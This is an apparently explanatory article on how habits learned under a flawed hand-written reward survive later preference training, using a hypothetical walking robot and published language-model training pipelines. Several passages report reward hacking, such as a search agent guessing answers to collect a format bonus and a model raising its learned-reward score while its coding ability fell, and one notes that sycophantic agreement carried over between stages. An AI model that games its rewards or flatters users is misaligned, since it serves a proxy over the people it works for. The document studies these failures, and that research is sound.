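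The penalty preserves everything in the reference policy equally. This works well when the policy was trained on good demonstrations, but after a flawed proxy stage, it preserves Walker's stamping along with its balance. To check whether the penalty is the cause, the designer can repeat the preference stage from the same parameters with a smaller $\beta_2$ or a different reference and see whether the stamping fades. If the comparisons also cover walking speed and balance, the penalty is less necessary for keeping those skills, and the designer can lower $\beta_2$ more safely.

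### Comparisons that show only old behaviour

Even without a penalty, the proxy can limit the final policy through the data, because a reward model's scores are unreliable for behaviour that appears in none of its training clips. In *FDPP*, for example, the learned reward stayed near zero for positions the first policy had not visited.

If familiar behaviour scores below zero, training can push the policy toward unfamiliar behaviour that scores near zero, which is how Walker might come to drag its feet. A score near zero can also steer training away from good behaviour. Suppose the reward model gives Walker's heavy gait −0.5 and its softer gait 0.5. The owners would love a gliding gait, but it has never appeared in a clip, so it scores about 0. Training then settles on the softer gait, and the owners never see the gliding one.

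Ziegler and colleagues compared collecting 60,000 labels throughout training with collecting them only on the starting model's output. Labellers preferred summaries from the model trained with labels collected throughout 64% of the time for posts and 65% for news. On simpler tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful style, the two methods did equally well with 5,000 labels. Labels on the starting model's output may be enough when the quality people care about is easy to recognise in any text.

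To find this problem, the designer needs clips from another source, such as a demonstration or a robot trained on a different proxy. The owners judge a few dozen pairs that include these clips, and the designer counts how often the reward model predicts their choices. If the model does well on Walker's own clips but little better than chance on the others, the comparisons have covered too narrow a range of behavior. The designer can fix this by adding the new clips to the training data. Training the policy longer on the same reward model would not help.

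### Too little randomness

Fresh comparisons only help if the policy produces something new to compare. *Entropy* measures how spread out its choices are:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a).$$

A policy that chooses evenly between two gaits has an entropy of 0.69. If it uses one of them 99% of the time, its entropy is 0.056.

Reinforcement learning often reduces entropy. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, show that, under simplifying assumptions, an update changes it in proportion to

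$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A(a)\,L(a)\,\pi(a)\big],$$

where $A(a)$ is how much better the action is than average, and $L(a)$ is how far its log-probability exceeds the average. Reinforcing a common action lowers entropy, while reinforcing a rare one raises it. Once a policy is fairly good, most of its successes come from common actions, so entropy tends to fall. In their experiments, GRPO, a popular algorithm for training language models, removed nearly 90% of it.

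This can become a feedback loop, since a policy that tries fewer alternatives has fewer chances to find a better one. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps as it stopped exploring. Small drops in exploration at each step compound, as *Long-MDR* (2026) points out. Suppose a quieter gait requires five unusual movements in a row, and Walker makes each one 10% of the time. It will try the whole sequence about once in 100,000 attempts. If the chance of each movement falls to 5%, it will try the sequence about once in 3.2 million attempts.

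Petrenko and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on competition mathematics and then on AppWorld, a set of tasks that require software tools, and they repeated the experiment in the opposite order. In both orders, averaged over three runs, the GRPO-trained models did much worse on the second task than models trained with methods that preserve entropy. This is some of the best evidence that one stage of reinforcement learning can impair learning in the next, though neither task used human comparisons. They also seem to have used the same method for both stages of each run, so GRPO's behaviour in the second stage may explain part of the gap.

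Low variety also weakens the learned reward as a training signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow if the reward model gives similar scores to everything the starting policy is likely to produce, even if it ranks every response correctly. The paper's lower bound on training time scales as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3. Suppose Walker's heavy and softer gaits score 1.3 and 1.7. If Walker uses each half the time, the variance is 0.04, but if it uses the softer gait only 1% of the time, the variance is 0.0016 and the bound is about three times as high. A reward model that works well for a varied policy could therefore work poorly for one trained through a long proxy stage.

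A policy should become more consistent as it learns, so falling entropy is not always a bad sign. *Long-MDR* treats it as a collapse only if entropy keeps falling after the reward has stopped improving. It then resumes training from the last copy saved before the collapse, with a larger bonus for varied actions and a lower learning rate. This test could miss the problem in a proxy stage, since Walker might lose every quiet gait while its proxy score is still rising. Entropy can also be misleadingly high, because random jitter in the joints raises it without producing a new gait. A more useful check is to measure the variation between clips in footfall force and other qualities the proxy leaves out.

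If the variety is shrinking, the designer can change how the proxy stage updates the policy. GRPO normally stops reinforcing an action once its probability has risen by 20% within a round of updates, and stops discouraging one once it has fallen by 20%. A variant called DAPO raises the upper limit to 28%, which lets the probability of rare but successful actions rise further in each round. Petrenko and colleagues adjust that limit automatically to keep entropy near its starting level. They also found that rounding probabilities to a common 16-bit number format made the limits favour common actions. In one task, correcting this and switching to a more precise format made DAPO's entropy rise instead of collapse, so some reported collapses may be due to numerical errors.

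For a policy that has already lost its variety, Mei and colleagues suggest training in two phases. The first adds an entropy bonus, which moves the policy towards one where the best action is the most likely. The second removes the bonus. In their single-state problem, the bound on the final shortfall then no longer depends on the starting parameters. The designer could use the same idea at the switch by raising Walker's exploration bonus for the first part of the preference stage. A very small bonus would do little, because the first phase takes exponentially longer as the bonus gets smaller.

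### Behaviours that score the same

Even a policy that explores freely will keep some old behaviors if the learned reward doesn't favor the alternatives. If the owners judge silent video, for example, the reward model may score a loud gait and a quiet gait equally. How often Walker uses each gait then depends on the policy it had when preference training began.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove a result about such ties for rewards that are either 0 or 1. Under certain conditions, policy gradient training converges to

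$$\pi^{\dagger} = \arg\min_{\pi:\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]=1} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Training finds the policy closest to the starting policy $\pi_0$ among all those that always succeed. It needs no explicit penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$, because the policy learns from its own attempts, which reflect what it already tends to do.

Suppose that when the preference stage starts, Walker uses a loud gait in 72% of runs, uses a quiet gait in 8%, and falls over in 20%. The reward is 1 for either gait and 0 for falling. Training moves Walker to the closest policy that never falls, which keeps the original ratio between the gaits, so Walker is now loud in 90% of runs and quiet in 10%. This policy's divergence from the starting policy is 0.22, compared with 0.73 for an even split between the gaits.

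The theorem describes an idealised update, and ordinary training can be worse. Under the plain softmax rule, the first update raises the loud gait's logit by 0.144$\eta$ and the quiet gait's by only 0.016$\eta$, because Walker uses the loud gait nine times as often. The loud gait's lead grows even though both gaits earn the same reward. A KL penalty to the starting policy would hold the ratio at nine to one, because equally rewarded behaviours keep the proportions they had in that policy.

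Shenfeld and colleagues tested for this conservatism in three language-model tasks and one robot task, using success as the only reward and no KL penalty. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while barely changing performance on older ones. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed example answers, did about as well on the new task but lost much more of the old skills. Reinforcement learning preserved more because it trained on the model's own current output. A version that used only correct answers preserved old skills just as well, while a method that used fixed examples of both good and bad answers did not. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reached the same conclusion about the model's own output.

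These experiments tested only whether useful skills survive, but the theorem applies to bad habits too. Walker should keep stamping when nobody can hear it, for the same reason that it keeps its balance when nobody asks about balance. This tendency does not protect skills that conflict with the new reward, which may be why Ding and colleagues' robot hands lost the ability to do their tasks when judges rewarded only natural movement.

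To test for a tie, the designer can have the reward model score pairs of clips that differ only in the suspected flaw. If the loud and quiet versions get nearly the same score, more training will not fix the problem. The owners need to hear the robot, so the designer should add sound to the clips, give the reward model a measurement of the noise, and collect new comparisons. If the owners hear both gaits and still don't mind the noise, the carry-over is harmless.

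### A network that has become hard to retrain

Even if the learned reward is right and the clips are varied, the network may be slow to change. Researchers call a network's declining ability to learn new things *plasticity loss*. A related problem is *primacy bias*, the tendency to overfit to early experience in a way that hinders later learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists changes that can accompany plasticity loss, including growing weights, redundant internal features and units that always output zero. According to *AltNet* (2025), the precise cause is still unknown, which makes it hard to tell directly whether a network has lost plasticity.

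The replay buffer is one source of primacy bias. Suppose Walker's proxy and preference stages each last a million steps, and the algorithm keeps every record and samples them evenly. At the start of the preference stage, all the records come from the proxy stage, and at the end half of them do. Averaged over the whole preference stage, 69% of the records used for training come from the proxy stage. Relabelling corrects their rewards, but the network still trains mostly on situations that the old policy produced.

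A common remedy is to reset part of the network, usually its last layers, and let it relearn from the buffer. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) found that an agent with repeated resets still overfitted to early data, because old records continued to dominate. A designer who resets Walker's network should therefore also delete old records or sample them less often.

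Shortening the proxy stage may not prevent plasticity loss. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the loss was greatest very early in training and became less severe after each later reset. The experiments reused each record heavily to make the effect easier to see.

The first stage also seems to shape what a network can easily learn next. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to classify images, with some classes much more common than others, then switched to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The networks took longer to learn the rare classes when the first stage had been more uneven. The share of images that a network could classify correctly within several attempts eventually shrank if the network had been through the first stage, but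 not if it had started from random parameters. This happened whether the second stage emphasised common classes, rare classes or neither.

Nguyen and colleagues then compared published language models with linear approximations around their starting points. A linear approximation can adjust how a model uses its existing features, but it can't build new ones. The divergence between model and approximation was 0.04 to 0.13 for four models trained by reinforcement learning, compared with 12.7 and 17.9 for two models after supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement-learning models had apparently learned mostly by reusing existing features. If Walker's proxy stage built no features related to footfall force, preference training might struggle to use that information. This is an extrapolation, since the first stages in these experiments were not reinforcement learning on a hand-written reward.

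Nguyen and colleagues also note that reinforcement learning left many parameters unchanged, but this is weaker evidence. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their own training with more precise numbers, almost all the parameters changed and performance stayed the same. The 16-bit format in their earlier run had been rounding small updates away.

Concentrating on what the first stage neglected can help, but it can also weaken other skills. Nguyen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model only on mathematics problems it found hard. As training continued, it solved more of the problems that the original model had failed to solve in 128 attempts, but it also began to fail easier ones. A preference stage that concentrated on quiet footsteps might likewise teach Walker to step softly but worsen its balance.

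The designer can check whether the network is the problem by training a fresh one to imitate Walker's current policy, then putting both through the same preference stage with the same fixed reward model. The copy starts with the same stamping gait but without the old network's training history. If the copy learns to step softly much sooner, the designer should continue with it. If both keep stamping, a new network won't help, and the designer should look again at the penalty, the comparisons and the variety of gaits.

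## The same order in language models

Many developers of language models now train first on rewards that a program computes by rule, such as 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one. Some then train on a reward model that scores qualities like helpfulness. Walker's pipeline has a similar order, but its designer distrusts the hand-written formula and relies on preferences to correct it. Developers of language models often trust the rule more than the learned reward, and some leave the learned reward until last because they expect the model to exploit it.

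### What a rule can check

The best-known example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its researchers began by training a model called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, using no human examples and no reward model. The reward was

$$r_{\text{rule}} = r_{\text{accuracy}} + r_{\text{format}}.$$

For a maths problem, a program compared the model's final answer with the reference answer. For a coding problem, it ran the model's code on a set of tests. The model received the format reward for putting its reasoning between two markers, separate from the answer.

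Like Walker's proxy, these rules are hand-written and incomplete. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition for American high-school students. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Readability had no effect on the reward, just as noise had no effect on Walker's proxy.

A correct answer is still much closer to what people want than forward speed is, so training on it for a long time is less dangerous. Rules about the form of a response are weaker stand-ins for what people want. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that a badly written summary can earn the full reward for staying under 300 words. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave a search agent a bonus for presenting an answer in the required box, but removed it after the agent learned to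 collect the bonus by guessing without searching.

The other big difference is that a language model is already competent when this training starts. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, samples 16 answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing about correctness from that question. For a problem that the model solves 15.6% of the time, the chance of at least one correct answer is

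$$1 - (1 - 0.156)^{16} \approx 0.93.$$

If the model solves it only 0.1% of the time, the chance is 1.6%. Walker's proxy rewards every small gain in speed, so it can train a policy from scratch. A reward for correct answers doesn't reward getting closer, so it needs a model that sometimes succeeds. When Chang and colleagues sampled eight answers to each candidate question for their search agent, the agent got all eight wrong on 15.5% of the questions and all eight right on 31.4%, so nearly half the questions could not help train it.

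### DeepSeek-R1, stage by stage

R1-Zero was not the model that DeepSeek meant people to use. The researchers used it to generate solutions to thousands of problems and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on these examples and gave it a first stage of reinforcement learning with one extra reward:

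$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}.$$

In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the reasoning mixed languages more and more without this reward, but not with it. The reward left maths performance about the same and made coding slightly worse. DeepSeek could correct this flaw of the first reward with another rule, rather than comparisons, because a program can count words in the wrong language. Walker's owners could do the same for noise if they had a microphone, but not for a gait that looks unpleasant.

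The researchers then ran a second supervised stage. They sampled several solutions to each problem from the model they had just trained and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other tasks, some of them reused from the training data of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.

The last stage was 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, and only the final 400 included preference rewards. The researchers trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by DeepSeek-V3 rather than by people. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and the researchers kept only the pairs with a clear average difference. They also matched the overall lengths of preferred and rejected responses so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones. They trained a separate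 safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and it scored each response individually.

During those 400 steps, DeepSeek still used rule-based rewards for maths, coding and logic problems, and used a learned reward for general requests. It therefore added a second reward for other prompts, whereas Walker's designer replaces the reward for the same behaviour.

The table shows each model's starting point and scores. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about format, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers to a baseline's.

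| Model | Starting weights | Training | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Accuracy and format rewards | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Thousands of rewritten solutions | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Dev1 | Rule-based rewards, including language | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | About 800,000 selected examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
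| R1 | Dev3 | Rule-based rewards, with preference rewards for the last 400 steps | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The last stage raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.5 points and the AIME score by only 1.7. The preference rewards probably explain most of the AlpacaEval gain, since rule-based training had raised that score by only 5.7 points between Dev1 and Dev2. However, an AI judge supplied both the training labels and the benchmark scores, so the gain may overstate how much more people would like the answers. There is also some human evidence from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models. R1 shared first place in the site's style-adjusted ranking a week after its release.

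### Passing on a skill through data

DeepSeek's researchers specify in an appendix that both supervised stages started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the original model before any fine-tuning, rather than from the network trained in the preceding stage. They discarded R1-Zero's parameters, and later Dev2's, so the first rule-based stages could influence R1 only through the solutions that the researchers selected. Dev3 retained the skill, scoring 78.1 on AIME against 74.0 for Dev2, the model that had produced most of its training data.

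A designer who trains a fresh copy on selected outputs can remove a flaw without having to train it away. Let $\pi_1$ be the first-stage policy. If the designer samples from it and keeps only the outputs that pass a filter, the training data follow the distribution

$$\pi_{\text{kept}}(y) = \frac{\pi_1(y)}{\Pr(\text{an output passes})}$$

for outputs that pass, and zero for the rest. Take the earlier Walker that used a loud gait nine times as often as a quiet one and sometimes fell. If the designer discards only the falls, a copy trained on the remaining runs will stamp as much as a policy that had gone on training with a reward for not falling. But if the designer also discards the loud runs, every remaining example is quiet, and the copy never practises stamping at all.

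DeepSeek's filter targeted flaws that someone had noticed, removing solutions whose reasoning mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. Flaws that nobody thought to check for would have passed into the new model at roughly their old frequency. Selection therefore can't replace fresh comparisons, which might reveal such flaws.

A fresh start also avoids problems in the old network, such as plasticity loss. It doesn't automatically restore lost variety, because a model trained to copy a repetitive policy also becomes repetitive on the same prompts. The 200,000 general examples should have limited this loss outside maths and coding.

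The separation from the rule-based stages was incomplete, however. The last stage of reinforcement learning used only rule-based rewards for its first 1,300 steps, and training with preference rewards then continued from the resulting weights. To isolate the effect of the fresh start, researchers would have to put both Dev2 and Dev3 through the same final stage, and DeepSeek's stage-by-stage scores don't include that comparison.

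Creating the supervised data took only about 5,000 GPU-hours, compared with 101,000 for training R1-Zero and 41,000 for training R1. For Walker, the equivalent would be to record the proxy-trained robot, delete the runs with heavy footsteps and train a new network to imitate the rest. This works only if the robot already walks quietly in some of the runs.

### Why the learned reward comes last

DeepSeek stopped after 400 steps of preference rewards because longer training led to reward hacking. In one run, the score from the helpfulness model kept rising while performance on competitive programming problems fell. The KL penalty was too weak to prevent this. Its coefficient was 0.001 in the first stage, and the researchers kept most settings for the last stage. With that coefficient, making a response ten times as likely adds only 0.0023 to the penalty, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct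 answer. They also replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep the model close to much earlier versions. Stopping early was the main protection, as it is in Walker's proxy stage, but here it was protection against the learned reward.

Amazon's *Rufus-Air* turned this into a general rule for ordering stages. Rewards that are hard to exploit come first and the preference reward comes last, so that the model spends less time training on a reward it might hack. After supervised fine-tuning, the 106-billion-parameter model trained in turn on reasoning, coding, instruction following, general tool use, software tasks and web search, and finally on a learned preference reward. Each stage started from the previous stage's parameters, so this pipeline is closer to Walker's than DeepSeek-R1's is.

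The final stage was also meant to fix two problems the earlier rewards had missed. Responses had grown longer without becoming more useful, and no earlier stage had explicitly checked them for harmful or incoherent content. Chang and colleagues used an existing open reward model and a length penalty. On Arena-Hard v2, where an AI judge compares models' answers, the score rose from 83.1 to 89.1 for difficult prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 for creative writing. Scores on the maths and instruction-following tests they monitored changed by at most 1.3 points.

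That stability depended on the choice of prompts. With an unfiltered set, the preference stage noticeably damaged coding and instruction following. With a more varied set, the reward rose slowly and scientific reasoning got worse, because the reward model could not score those prompts reliably.

Even after the preference stage, the model scored lower on creative writing than the developer's own release from the same base model, which scored 60.3. Rule-based training may have weakened the model's writing, and the preference stage may have only partly repaired it. But the published creative-writing scores start just before the last stage, so the supervised examples could equally be the cause.

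Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their conclusions come from experience rather than full ablations, experiments that change one part of a system at a time. They did compare two starting points for instruction-following training, and the model gained more, especially on the most complex instructions, if it had already trained on reasoning. The reasoning and instruction-following stages both came before the learned preference reward, so the comparison doesn't show that preferences should come last.

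*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a similar recipe, with rule-based rewards for many tasks, then software engineering, then human preferences. It gives largely practical reasons for separating the stages, such as how long software tasks take to run. The paper is evidence that developers use this order, but not that the opposite order would be worse. Developers can also skip human preferences. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a reward model would only have added noise, because every prompt in its reinforcement learning data had an answer that a program could check.

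### Pipelines that put preferences first

Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe, uses the opposite order. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, continues with direct preference optimisation, and ends with rule-based rewards (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). The Olmo 3 models follow the same sequence. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a test of part of it, in which a 7-billion-parameter model received 1,000 steps of rule-based training from two starting points. The model that had already trained on preferences consistently did better than the one with only supervised training.

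This supports including a preference stage, but it doesn't test the order, because the second model never trained on preferences. The preferences were also unusual because, for most pairs, the researchers treated a response from a 32-billion-parameter model as better than one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Such pairs mostly teach the model to write like the larger one, so the stage may have been closer to extra skill training than to training on what people want. Flaws can carry over in this order too. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after the preference stage and stayed high through the rule-based one.

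Wang and colleagues on NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade team provide more direct evidence. They first tried training on maths and coding before preferences and instruction following, which is close to Walker's order. They abandoned that order after finding that maths training worked better on a model already trained on preferences. The table tracks their 8-billion-parameter model's results through the new order. ArenaHard is an earlier version of the benchmark used for *Rufus-Air*, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

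| After this stage | ArenaHard | IFEval | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 |
| Learned preferences | 90.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 |
| Instruction following, by rule | 88.0 | 90.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 |
| Maths, by rule | 87.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 67.4 |
| Coding and software, by rule | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 |

The preference stage produced 10.5 of the 14.4 points gained in coding, although its prompts contained no maths or competitive programming. Wang and colleagues attribute this to shorter, less repetitive answers, which leave more room for reasoning within a fixed length. Some of the gain may have little to do with preferences, because the stage also limited responses to 12,000 tokens and unfinished responses usually got low scores. A hand-written penalty on length might have produced part of it.

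Most of the preference gain then remained after three rule-based stages, with ArenaHard falling only from 90.1 to 87.9. The preference stage did more damage to earlier skills, lowering IFEval by 20.7 points before rule-based training restored it. A developer who ended with that preference stage would have needed another way to reverse the loss.

It is less clear how much the starting point matters for maths. Wang and colleagues say that starting from a preference-trained model is crucial and greatly reduces the number of training steps. But when they applied their maths recipe to five different 8-billion-parameter models, all five reached about 90% on AIME 2024 within 500 steps. Skipping the instruction-following stage between preference training and maths training also gave very similar results. These findings suggest that the earlier stages mostly affected how fast the models learned, at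 least on a test where scores were already high.

The team also tried swapping the preference and instruction-following stages, and report "much worse results" but give no scores. But their next model, described in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), used the swapped order, with rule-based instruction following first, preferences in the middle, and coding and software last. They found that instruction-following training could harm performance on human preferences, while later preference training had a negligible effect on instruction following.

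The two findings conflict only if there is one correct order for every model. The second team had better supervised data, more varied tasks and a reward model that writes out its judgement instead of only producing a number. Wang and colleagues had suggested that such a reward model might stop the preference stage from damaging instruction following. Yang and colleagues conclude that the best order depends on the model and how it learns. Their explanation is plausible, but they changed several things at once, so we can't tell which one made the new order work.

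### Combining the stages

The order matters less if neither stage has to survive the other. Yang and colleagues took three versions of their model, each strong in a different area, and used them as teachers for a single student. The student wrote a response, and the teacher for that type of prompt scored each token by

$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}} - \log \pi_{\text{student}},$$

which is positive when the teacher was more likely than the student to choose that token. The maths teacher was the model from before any reinforcement learning, because some rule-based training had shortened the model's reasoning and could make it worse at maths. The preference teacher had trained on preferences directly from that same early model.

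On difficult ArenaHard v2 prompts, 52 steps of this training raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5. Ordinary preference training from the same starting point reached 81.7 after 100 steps and 80.7 after 160. The comparison doesn't count the computation used to train the teachers, but it shows that a developer can train skills in parallel and then combine them, instead of hoping that each stage will preserve the skills learned in the previous one.

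However, earlier training can affect how well this works. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that rule-based training could make a student model much stronger but cause later learning from a teacher to harm it. Two models with equal accuracy also responded very differently to the same kind of rule-based training, depending on how they had reached that accuracy. These experiments did not include preference rewards, but they suggest that the order should not be chosen from each stage's scores alone.

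Another option is to train on both rewards at once. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), on a Korean and English reasoning model, reports that preference training after rule-based training slightly weakened reasoning. The researchers then mixed prompts for both kinds of training in every batch, which preserved the gains from both.

Their KL penalty may explain part of the original problem. It had a coefficient of 0.1 and kept the model close to the supervised version from before the rule-based stage. If the sequential version used the same penalty, its best policy would have depended only on that supervised version and the learned reward. With enough training, the model would have kept its improved reasoning only where the learned reward favoured it. Keeping a model close to a version from before the first stage can therefore remove the skill that stage was meant to teach, along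 with any bad habits. Mixing the batches put the rule-based reward back into the objective.

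## Whether preference training undoes a flawed first reward

The pipeline's last premise is that replacing a rough reward removes its errors. But a KL penalty, narrow comparisons or a tie in the learned reward could each keep Walker stamping. These are only possible ways for a habit to survive, and researchers need an experiment to find out how often habits do survive.

### An experiment that isolates carry-over

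A researcher could run this experiment in simulation, using a hidden score to answer the comparisons. It needs three groups of Walkers that cross a room equally reliably. The first trains on a reward for speed and uprightness and learns to stamp. The second trains on a different flawed proxy, perhaps one that rewards speed and a low torso, and learns to walk softly but in a crouch. The third, neutral group trains on the hidden score itself. A real designer couldn't do that, but this group shows what the preference stage produces when there is no flaw to remove. All three groups get the same amount of training before the switch, then identical preference stages with the same number of comparisons.

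The crouching group is needed because any proxy stage might leave a network harder to retrain, whatever the proxy rewarded. Suppose the experiment gave these invented results:

| Starting policy | Final footfall force | Final crouch |
|---|---|---|
| Stamping proxy | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Crouching proxy | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Neutral | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The stamping group ends with 0.25 more footfall force than the neutral group. The crouching group never learned to stamp but also ends 0.05 above neutral, so 0.05 of the stamping group's excess probably comes from having trained on a flawed proxy of any kind. The other 0.20 is specific to the stamping proxy. If both proxy groups had ended at 0.45, a general loss of flexibility would be the more likely explanation, and a better formula might not help.

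The researcher should measure all three groups throughout the preference stage. If a gap is still shrinking at the end, the researcher should continue training, but if it has stopped shrinking, they should try a different remedy.

The experiment also needs many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a carry-over of size $d$ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

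runs, where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs from the same start. For the drone policies that Merk and colleagues trained on their hand-written reward, $s$ was 191 points. Detecting a carry-over that large would take about 16 runs per group, and detecting one half that size would take 64. With four runs per group, a researcher could reliably detect only a carry-over twice as large as the spread.

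Three recent studies come close to this design, but none follows a hand-written reward with a preference stage. Their evidence on whether preference training undoes a flawed first reward is therefore indirect. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on two hand-written goals in turn. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) replaced one learned reward with another several times and compared different starting points. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) let language models exploit a hand-written coding reward and looked for wider effects.

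### Old goals in new mazes

Brown and Young's agents see small mazes as pictures and learn to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent gains 1 point for reaching the object and loses 0.1 for every other step. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of 12 objects for 3 million steps, then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on each of eight objects, producing 96 two-stage agents. Eight of these had the same goal in both stages, so they trained as long as the others but without a change of goal.

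To find out what the agents had learned to pursue, the researchers put them in mazes with two objects and recorded which one they reached first. They tested 276 pairs, with 100 mazes per pair. The agents chose consistently enough that the Bradley-Terry formula could describe their choices with a score for each object. On pairs held out from the fitting, the scores predicted the more frequent choice about 90% of the time.

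After the second stage, the agents still pursued features of their first goal, even those the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents were more attracted to that feature, and less attracted to the new one, than they would have been with second-stage training alone.

Brown and Young explain both effects with a small model. Each feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on a goal raises the values of that goal's features until the whole object reaches a target value $v^*$. If all features are equally easy to learn, the update is

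$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{v^* - w_{\text{old}}\cdot\phi}{\lVert\phi\rVert^2}\,\phi,$$

where $w$ is the list of feature values and $\phi$ has a 1 for each feature of the goal and a 0 for every other feature. The full model also lets some features learn faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another.

If the target is 4 and values start at zero, training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the agent then trains on a black cross, the cross shape already contributes 2, so training adds only 1 each to black and cross.

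| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Given a choice between a red ring and a black ring, the agent that trained only on the black cross picks black 88% of the time. The two-stage agent picks red 73% of the time, although its latest goal was black.

Red keeps its value because the second stage contains no red objects, so chasing red never lowers the agent's reward. Walker's preference stage is different because the clips show stamping, which the owners can mark down. The maze results therefore apply best to situations that the comparisons leave out. If the owners judge Walker only on flat floors, it may learn to walk softly there but keep stamping on the stairs.

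The weak value of black also suggests that speed and uprightness, the two features Walker's proxy shares with its owners' true reward, could interfere with learning to value quiet steps. The interference should be weaker than in the mazes, because Walker has to step quietly to get the full reward. In the mazes, an agent can get the full reward by following the cross and ignoring colour.

Brown and Young also tested how much the order of training mattered. A version of their model based only on the last stage predicted the agents' choices worse than the full model, while a version that included both stages without their order did nearly as well as the full model. The order of training therefore mattered much less than what an agent had trained on, although order effects were strong when the two goals shared a feature. Each agent was a single run with one type of network, so the overall patterns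 are more reliable than the result for any one pair of goals.

### Continuing from a damaged policy

Wolf and colleagues studied whether repeated rounds of comparisons cure over-optimisation, which is reward hacking of a learned reward model. Their policy was a language model with 410 million parameters that had already been trained on example answers. In each round, the policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a model with 7 billion parameters chose between them in place of human judges. The researchers trained a reward model on those choices, then trained the policy on that reward model for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds, using eight random seeds for every configuration except one, which had four seeds.

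For the question of carry-over, the important choice is where each new round starts. The researchers compared three options:

| Each round starts from | Result over four rounds |
|---|---|
| The original supervised model | The most robust, with the best balance of true reward and divergence |
| A mixture of the last round's starting and final parameters | Steady improvement on average, but badly over-optimised runs did not recover |
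| The last round's final policy | Over-optimised again in the second round, and the average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth |

The mixture uses the formula

$$\theta^{\text{start}}_k = (1-\eta)\,\theta^{\text{start}}_{k-1} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1},$$

where $\theta_{k-1}$ are the parameters at the end of the last round and $\eta$ sets how much of that round's training to keep. With $\eta = 0.5$, a round starts halfway between the last round's beginning and its end. Neither the mixture nor the last policy caught up with the supervised model as a starting point.

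The runs that continued from the last policy trained their reward models on a sample of comparisons from every round. Runs that sampled comparisons in the same way but restarted from the supervised model improved each time. So the comparisons were good enough to train a better policy from the supervised model, but not to repair the damaged policy.

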